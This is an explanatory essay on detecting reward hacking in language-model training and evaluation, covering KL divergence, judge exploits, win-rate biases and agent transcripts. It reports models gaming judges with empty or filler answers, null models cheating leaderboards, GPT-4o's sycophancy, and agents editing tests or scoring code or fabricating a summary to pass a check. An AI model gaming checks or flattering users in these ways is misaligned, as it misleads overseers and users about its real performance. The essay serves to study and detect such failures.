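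A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may also be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking when a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. With reasoning judges, the larger model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found an effective way to earn high rewards. Someone has to read the answers to tell whether they improved or only became more appealing to both judges, because the two reward curves alone can't distinguish these cases.

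*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives the clearest example of a shared error that is almost invisible in averages. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so they made the judges stricter.

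The strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name 187 such capitals. After training with one judge at its strictest setting, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the capital of the Roman Empire. The training data contained only 12 such capitals that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased that knowledge.

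A panel of judges did not help. Judges from four developers rejected largely the same correct answers, and the two models in the study still lost 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known when a majority vote of five judges set the reward. A far stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, taught the models to abstain without this loss, as did a judge that could see the correct answer.

But an average can hide the damage even when the score is correct. Yue and Vance used the true answers to recalculate the reward that Llama had earned with two of the judges at a more moderate strictness. It was 81 or 82 out of 100, compared with 82 at the lenient setting, and the model gave only a third as many wrong answers. The model was already refusing to answer about 40% of the questions about former capitals it knew, but these numbers make the stricter judges look like an improvement. Yue and Vance recommend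 sorting refusals by kind of question. A reader who sees one "I don't know" about Yugoslavia may take it for honest uncertainty, but would easily notice the pattern in a page of refusals about Yugoslavia, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire.

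## When does KL divergence give warning, and when does it stay quiet?

KL divergence doesn't require a second scorer, so a judge's mistakes can't distort it, though it also doesn't measure quality. It rises sharply when a policy stops producing most of what the reference model would write, but barely changes when the policy develops one recurring flaw and otherwise writes as before.

### From a distance to a penalty

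For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model ρ is

KL(π, ρ) = E[log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes the output y, and E is the average over outputs sampled from the policy. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain summary, that summary contributes log 20, or about 3 nats. A summary that the policy has become less likely to write contributes a negative amount, although the average can never fall below zero.

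Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built this into the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the score of the summary above by 0.3. In some tasks, labellers judged only the style of a text, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Group Relative Policy Optimization usually puts the penalty in a separate term of the training objective, for much the same purpose.

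Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL near a target (8 nats in one case). When the KL exceeds the target, this controller raises β by up to 2% per update. The KL curve is then less useful as a warning, because a working controller keeps it near the target whatever the policy learns. Plotting β as well helps, since a steady climb means that training keeps pushing the policy away from the reference model.

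Without a penalty, a rising KL curve is normal. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a penalty worked like stopping early, in that it didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Because growth is normal, a team has to look for a sudden change in the curve or a departure from earlier runs.

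### Collapse to short or empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapse in which KL divergence surged while the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was training on reasoning problems, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the correct answer to each problem and decided whether the policy's response matched it. KL divergence and response length were both very different in a run that did not collapse.

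The surge follows from the formula for KL divergence. A reference model almost never stops after a word or two. If it did so once in a million answers and the policy did so every time, the KL divergence would be at least the natural log of 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

The curves showed that the policy had changed drastically, but someone had to read the outputs to see how it was earning its reward. Its responses had become bare openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking them correct. Once they knew the phrases, Zhao and colleagues could try them on other judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 28.9% of the time, and the judge from the collapsed run accepted it 67% of the time. They then trained new judges with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the opening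 sentence of a solution, labeled as a wrong answer. The new judges accepted almost none of the test phrases, even though the extra examples did not include them.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured how often such collapses happen. They trained a 0.5B-parameter model on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a 30B judge and ten random seeds, and plotted response length and the number of wrong answers the judge accepted. Five of the ten runs collapsed, which they defined as the judge accepting at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000 outputs.

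In one run, the model wrote coherent mathematics up to step 149, then its answers quickly got shorter. At step 167 it answered a question about an integer with 16 divisors by repeating "AuthProvider" more than 30 times, and the judge accepted this. By step 170 it was producing empty strings, which the judge also accepted. Someone who read samples every hundred steps would have seen ordinary solutions at step 100 and empty outputs at step 200.

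Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on easier, school-level problems, where three of ten runs collapsed. They examined all 13,190 wrongly accepted outputs from the 20 runs and found that 88% were empty. Some of the rest were stray pieces of chat formatting or sentences in the style of "You are a helpful assistant".

Li and colleagues' figures for individual runs on the school problems also show how well answer length works as an alarm. Over the last 30 steps, the three collapsed runs averaged 0, 34 and 40 words per answer, while every other run averaged at least 69. An alarm set at 50 words would have picked out exactly those three. But they also trained ten policies with a judge they had made more resistant to such tricks. None of those runs collapsed by their definition, yet three ended below 50 words, one of them at zero. The same alarm would have gone off for all three, and someone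 would have had to read the answers and verdicts to learn that the judge was mostly not being fooled.

Sometimes the judge's own text shows why it accepted a wrong output. When Li and colleagues switched to a judge that writes out its reasoning, all five runs collapsed, and the judge wrongly accepted about half of all outputs. The policy's solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and the judge filled in an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the solution.

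### Short answers that were correct

A policy can also collapse when the scorer makes no mistakes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single geometry problem. The average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46 by step 58, with most of the decline in the first 20 steps. Benchmark accuracy fell later, from 65% to 48% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 40% to 25% on another competition set. The paper recommends monitoring answer length as an early sign of collapse.

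The rewarded answer to the geometry problem was the number 40 in a box, with no working. The number was correct, so the automatic check had worked properly. The length curve resembles the one from the run with bare openers, but the judge needed fixing in that run, whereas here the policy was rewarded for a final answer regardless of how it got there.

Reading other difficult problems revealed a different fault, an incorrect stored answer. In one, the task is to find how much Henry spent on pills over 14 days. The stored answer, $41, is the cost for one day, so a policy that correctly works out $574 gets no reward. Training on this problem can only teach the policy to misread the question, and no plot of reward, length or KL divergence would reveal that.

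The study trained separate models on ten such difficult problems. In seven of these runs the reward reached 0.98 or more, but accuracy on MATH-500, which had started at 64%, ended between 48% and 71%. KL divergence might help tell the harmful runs from the useful ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* plots one easy, one medium and one difficult problem, and reaching a high reward on the difficult one took much larger KL growth than on the other two. One example of each kind is too few to show whether larger growth reliably means harm.

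### How early does length give warning?

Response length is easy to record and often changes visibly when a policy degenerates, but neither the direction nor the timing of the change is reliable. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5B model for its own confidence in the programs it wrote, with no tests to check them. Accuracy improved at first. By step 100, answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on how the reward measured confidence, and had lost most of their reasoning.

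With a KL penalty of β = 0.005, answers still shrank to between roughly 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, although accuracy held up slightly better for some of the reward measures. In other runs, answers grew to about 8,100 tokens, just under the limit of 8,192, so an alarm for short answers would have missed those runs.

Shorter answers can also be an improvement. For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained models on real test results. One set of training settings produced answers averaging about 3,600 tokens with 17.7% accuracy, compared with 5,300 tokens and 15.4% for the default settings.

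*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which answer length was a late warning sign. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions that the policy answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The policy had learned to look busy and well formatted, like a good agent, while becoming a worse one. Answers became excessively long only at step 1,302. The long answers led the team to suspect that the length limit was cutting answers off, so they doubled it. This did not fix the problem, and after the collapse returned at step 1,416, they concluded that the shape of the reward was at fault.

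Answer length can change direction within one run. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, the answers became much longer before they shrank to nine tokens.

### Why a narrow habit barely moves KL

All these collapses changed nearly every answer. Most habits are much narrower. Suppose that some feature, such as a flattering opening, appears in 1% of the reference model's answers and 10% of the policy's, and that nothing else changes. Answers with the feature have become ten times as likely. Answers without it have become slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.90/0.99. Averaging the log ratios over the policy's answers gives

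KL = 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 ≈ 0.14 nats

Any other change in the policy's writing adds to this total, so 0.14 nats is the smallest KL divergence possible with the tenfold rise. The same calculation works for other shifts.

| Share of reference model's answers | Share of policy's answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0275% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 |
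| 1% | 100% | 4.61 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

The first row has the same proportional rise as "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers, starting from an assumed one answer in ten thousand. A change of 0.0001 nats would be invisible on a plot. The last row shows that losing a behaviour also adds little KL divergence. If a policy drops a warning that used to appear in half of all answers, KL rises by only 0.69 nats, because it is averaged over what the policy still writes.

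Early experiments used far larger KL divergences. The 2019 experiment had a target of 8 nats, and Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling up to about 6 nats and then about 10. For that method, KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 outputs and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Choosing the better of two outputs gives 0.19 nats by this formula, more than the tenfold rise in flattery produced. A limit of 8 nats lets a policy do in every answer something that the reference model did in one answer out of 3,000, since log 3,000 is about 8.

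Some training programs report KL divergence per token instead of per answer. In a 500-token answer, the tenfold rise is about 0.0003 nats per token, which noise can easily hide.

Gao and colleagues say that a very small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget, and that other changes raise KL divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward. Suppose a long answer has 400 places where the reference model is evenly split between two equally good words. If the policy chooses one of them 60% of the time, each place adds 0.02 nats, for a total of about 8. Readers would hardly notice the difference, but those 8 nats use the entire budget of the 2019 experiment and are more than 50 times the KL divergence of the new flattering habit.

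KL values from different methods are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. An unusually high value is a good reason to read samples, which are still worth reading when the value is low.

### The flipped sign

The KL penalty can even keep a policy's text fluent when the policy is optimizing for the wrong thing. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue text in a positive tone, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy was rewarded for the text people rated worst. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still learned to stay close to natural language while minimizing its ratings.

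The labellers' instructions said to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The output was fluent, but under those instructions it deserved the lowest possible rating. A KL curve would probably have looked normal, because the penalty still limited how far the policy moved. Reading almost any sample would have exposed the fault at once.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

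## How did exploits win preference comparisons?

Unlike KL divergence, a win rate reflects raters' judgements of quality, so a model that writes only obscenities should lose almost every comparison. But a vote doesn't record why an output won. If raters favour length, flattery or anything else that is easy to produce, a model can win more often by producing it.

### From votes to a win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain the calculation for AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark. The model under test and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

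win rate = 100 · E[f(z, b, x)]

Here x is an instruction, z and b are the two models' answers to it, and f is the judge's probability. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 70% into 30%.

Quality enters this formula only through f, so any bias in the rater also biases the win rate. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but the first model's answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The rater compares the content carefully in 40% of pairs, splitting those votes evenly, and picks the longer answer in the other 60%. The first model then wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 68%, of the comparisons. Collecting more votes would make this estimate more precise but would not move it toward the 50% expected for equally good answers.

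### Summaries that copied the source

Ziegler and colleagues ran into such a bias in 2019. Besides the experiment on positive tone, they used human labels to train policies that summarised Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each final comparison, they sampled 1,024 texts and had three labellers choose between two summaries of each text by majority vote.

The policies trained on 60,000 labels beat the human-written reference summaries on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These percentages come from majority votes, which exaggerate a lead somewhat. If each labeller independently had a 75% chance of preferring the policy's summary, the policy would win 84% of the majority votes. Still, Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrisome, and a small model from 2019 was unlikely to write so much better than people.

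A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text beat the reference summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. It also narrowly beat the trained policies, winning 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news. Nobody had trained this baseline to please the labellers, so its wins had to come from what the labellers preferred.

Ziegler and colleagues then found that their policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The copying was selective. News summaries opened with the article's first three words in 78% of cases overall, but in only 1% of cases where the article began with a preamble such as "Fully charged:". The starting model also skipped preambles, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

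One of the published summaries is about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane grounded in China by bad weather. The summary is fluent and informative, and nothing in it looks wrong. A reader can see that the policy copied the text from the article only by comparing the two.

The researchers also checked accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each collection. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every claim in the summary.

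| Model | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only (the copier) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copied sentences usually stay true, while the models that paraphrased were more likely to swap names or merge sentences into false statements. Anyone who mainly wants a reliable summary would be right to prefer the copier to the other three models, as labellers did. Its wins over them therefore reflect a real advantage, even though the researchers had hoped for a model that would use its own words.

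Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. The starting model occasionally copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the copying.

The researchers suspect that labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people because they were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so a labeller who mainly checks for copying can work faster. Labels were arriving throughout training, which made quality control difficult, and the team failed to notice and penalise the shortcut. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told labellers to mark a summary down for any information that was not in the source, and people who summarise freely sometimes add a detail. No experiment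 separated these possibilities.

Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same labellers who trained it. A high win rate then shows that the policy has learned what those labellers reward, which may not be what the researchers want, so they published samples for readers to judge. They also suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a summary's faults instead of choosing a favourite.

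### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

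Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these clicks and that the reward model was too easy to overoptimize. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who wrote a business plan may enjoy praise for it that would do nothing for a hired labeller.

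Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. These tests track clicks on the thumbs buttons, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. OpenAI had also trained the new model partly on thumbs clicks, so a good result could mean either that the model had become more useful or that it had become better at earning clicks.

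OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI chose to launch because users in the test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the original system prompt also had unintended effects. The thumbs-up reward was therefore probably not the only cause.

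The Decoder gives a different account of the warning. It reports that the version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and found it too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. If that is right, OpenAI overruled a warning that identified the exact fault. OpenAI's account is first-hand, but the company had an interest in making the warning sound vague. The public evidence does not show which account is correct.

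Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that even earlier, in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. After the April launch, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. The Decoder reports that the March version, to which OpenAI returned, also had a sycophancy problem. Comparing a new version with one that already flatters users can't reveal how much flattery the two share.

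If OpenAI's account is accurate, there is a reasonable case for its decision to launch. Lambert estimates that the company had roughly a hundred or more signals to check, and nearly all of them looked good. Models often seem odd during development, and people who test one for long enough can convince themselves that it is good or bad. Many programmers, for example, considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of its odd behaviour, but the faults were minor. Lambert wonders whether the new GPT-4o was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

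Vague unease among testers is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 but also about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Cancelling every update that made testers uneasy would stop 35 launches, only 8 of which had a serious fault. But the testers' unease still raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 23%, which is enough to justify a delay while someone reads conversations from the A/B test and looks for a pattern. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update because of the testers' impressions, but it could also have delayed the launch briefly to find out what caused them.

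OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first public explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A vote on a single answer can't measure how months of agreement affect someone, so improving the A/B tests may require following users for longer as well as asking them different questions.

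### Correcting for length

Length bias is the easiest of these biases to measure, and AlpacaEval's judge strongly favored longer answers. Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, compared the win rates with those for the standard prompt, and then applied a statistical correction for length.

| Model | Concise prompt: raw, corrected | Standard prompt: raw, corrected | Detailed prompt: raw, corrected |
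|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so a request for more detail was enough for it to beat itself 64% of the time. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a model of the judge's choices:

P(win) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction term)

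The function σ turns a score into a probability, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the typical size of that difference. The constant φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice, and tanh limits the effect of very large differences. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Setting ΔL to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

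The length correction made Mixtral's win rate almost independent of the prompt, while Claude 2.1's still varied by 12 points. Some of that variation may be bias that the formula missed, but more detailed answers can also be more useful, and win rates alone can't distinguish the two effects. On the full leaderboard, open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

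A correction for one bias can help a model that exploits another. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. Their most successful constant text had a raw win rate of 76.9% against GPT-4 Turbo's real answers on AlpacaEval. The length correction raised this to 86.5% because the formula compensated for the text's shortness. The best verified real model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge.

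Zheng and colleagues crafted the text to exploit the judge, and they describe the work as mainly a proof of concept. Constant answers consisting only of claims to be accurate and well organised won less than 1% of comparisons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often honest developers get inflated scores, and it used a judge that is now old. But it shows that a submission can take a leading position on such a leaderboard without answering any questions. Reading two of the 805 answers would have been enough to discover that the submission answered none of them.

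### Llama 4 on LMArena

Human votes can also reward presentation. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The developer Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, which attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes how other testers soon reported that Maverick performed noticeably worse elsewhere.

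LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, including the prompts, both answers and the votes, so anyone could read what people had voted for. The model's answers were consistently long, heavily formatted and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and it tightened its policies. The standard Maverick, which people could download, came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

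The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference somewhat. The Decoder notes that leaderboard scores were often very close, and that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Meta denied training on benchmark questions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later acknowledged in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for the leaderboard.

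*Feedback Forensics* (2025) later measured the differences that readers had noticed between the two versions of Maverick, comparing them on a long list of traits. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the leaderboard version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italic text, 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question. The two versions hardly differed in how often they refused a request or gave harmful information. The tuning for votes thus shows up mainly in how the model addressed people, although the comparison did not cover whether its answers were correct.

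Selective publication may also have raised Meta's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the leaderboard for letting some companies test models privately and publish only selected results. The newsletter *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models* reports the study's figure of 27 private Meta variants before the Llama 4 release, and notes that LMArena disputed the claims. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even without an exploit. If 27 variants were equally good, the luckiest would on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. Inspecting the winner's answers could not reveal this inflation, because it comes from the choice among scores.

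### What style corrections remove

LMArena already had a correction for presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had introduced it in August 2024 to investigate why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. A standard rating model gives each model a strength β. Their version adds the difference in style between the two answers:

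P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · Δ)

Δ measures how two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ measures how strongly each of these features is associated with winning. For length, Δ is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 give 0.33, though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Length had by far the strongest association with winning. After correction for these features, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

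The same correction moved the experimental Llama 4 from second place to fifth. It didn't account for enthusiasm or compliments, so LMArena added tone and emojis in late April. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that the experimental Llama 4 dropped when the ranking took tone into account. After controlling for tone, the number of emojis made practically no difference. Someone reading the published conversations might well have blamed the emojis, their most conspicuous feature, so it helps to check impressions from reading with a measurement.

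Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, a pattern that would be hard to interpret without the prompts. Arena suggests that this happens because some users ask a model to insult them for fun and dislike a half-hearted attempt. In those conversations the user requested a harsh tone, so treating it as only a matter of style would penalise the better answer.

Style corrections have since become common. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, applies a style correction by default.

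In the largest recent study of such a correction, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 Compar:IA votes on French conversations with 116 models. They removed text that appeared after the vote, so each measurement covers only what the user could have seen. Among answers with otherwise similar formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise a model's chance in an even match from 50% to about 54%. After they also accounted for length and language, the increase in odds fell to 11%.

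Such small advantages add up when a model formats nearly every answer the same way. With the full correction, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The evidence does not support treating the corrected ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the correlation with that score was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full correction. The formatting correction also lowered agreement with the six other benchmarks they tested, though each difference was small enough to be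 chance.

Dubois and colleagues considered their length correction an improvement because it raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured longer answers. The higher correlation suggests that the automatic judge had given length more weight than people did, but it doesn't show whether people gave it too much.

Formatting may sway voters who pay little attention to the content, and correcting for it would then remove a bias. But better models may also organise their answers better, so the correction could remove part of what makes them good. Zilinskas and colleagues cannot tell how much each contributes, and they recommend publishing rankings both with and without the correction. They found that bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in conversations with one user message, but only 7% higher odds in longer ones.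 This fits the idea that bold text matters most at a glance, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. An experiment to measure the effect of formatting would have to change it while keeping the content fixed.

Automatic judges show a similar preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. This matters beyond leaderboards because preference data also trains reward models. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a format.

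Changing the raters' task may work better than correcting their votes. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the answers in a pair differed by an average of 14 tokens and contained little formatting, so annotators had few chances to be swayed by length or formatting. Written justifications also let researchers read the raters' reasons. If Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had written "every sentence is in the article" beside their choices, the researchers might have found the shortcut before training ended.

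## What did transcripts show behind benchmark pass rates?

Bold text and compliments make no difference to a program that runs tests, but the program usually checks only what the model submits. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, may search files, edit code and look things up before it submits anything. The transcript records those steps.

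*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to complete a set of written tasks and save the answers in one file. One task description, which should have contained an article to summarise, was empty. The model's instructions described a loose check that would look for an answer to every task in the right format. In one transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds the empty file, reads the scoring program and makes up a summary of a nonexistent article. This passes the check, whereas leaving the task out would have failed.

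A pass rate can include cheats along with real solutions. Suppose a model passes 130 of 200 tasks, or 65%, and the transcripts show that 20 of those passes were cheats. Counting the cheats as failures lowers the score to 110 out of 200, or 55%. Discarding those runs gives 110 out of 180, or 61%, but this is fair only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly on hard ones, the remaining tasks are easier and the score is too high.

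The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a shortcut as cheating if the evaluator did not intend it, whether or not the instructions forbade it or the model understood that it was unwelcome. Such shortcuts mean that the score may not measure the intended skill, and they put models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage in comparisons.

### Scores that looked too good

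An implausibly high score can be the first sign that an agent cheated. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that agents had cheated to get "impossibly high" results on its tasks. Some had changed the tests or the scoring code, and others had accessed an existing answer that the evaluation used to check their work. NIST notes that these attempts often succeeded.

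An impossible score is clearly wrong, but you have to look at the run to tell whether the cause was a faulty task, a measurement bug or an agent that changed the measurement. Smaller cheats are harder to notice because the scores they produce are plausible. If the task is to speed up a program, a running time of zero looks suspicious, but a faked 10% improvement looks like good work.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Some of those attempts may have failed, and o3 may have been able to do some of the tasks honestly, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how much cheating raised its score.

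METR now routinely searches its evaluation runs for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process, which covers about 1,000 runs per model, with six attempts at each task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day.

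More tests do not necessarily replace human review. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks against human review: a judge, a check for edited test files, and extra tests hidden from the agent. The extra tests improved detection only minimally.

### One set of runs, three scores

METR reports an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends working. This horizon can change greatly depending on how METR treats runs in which the agent cheated.

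| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | no figure | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
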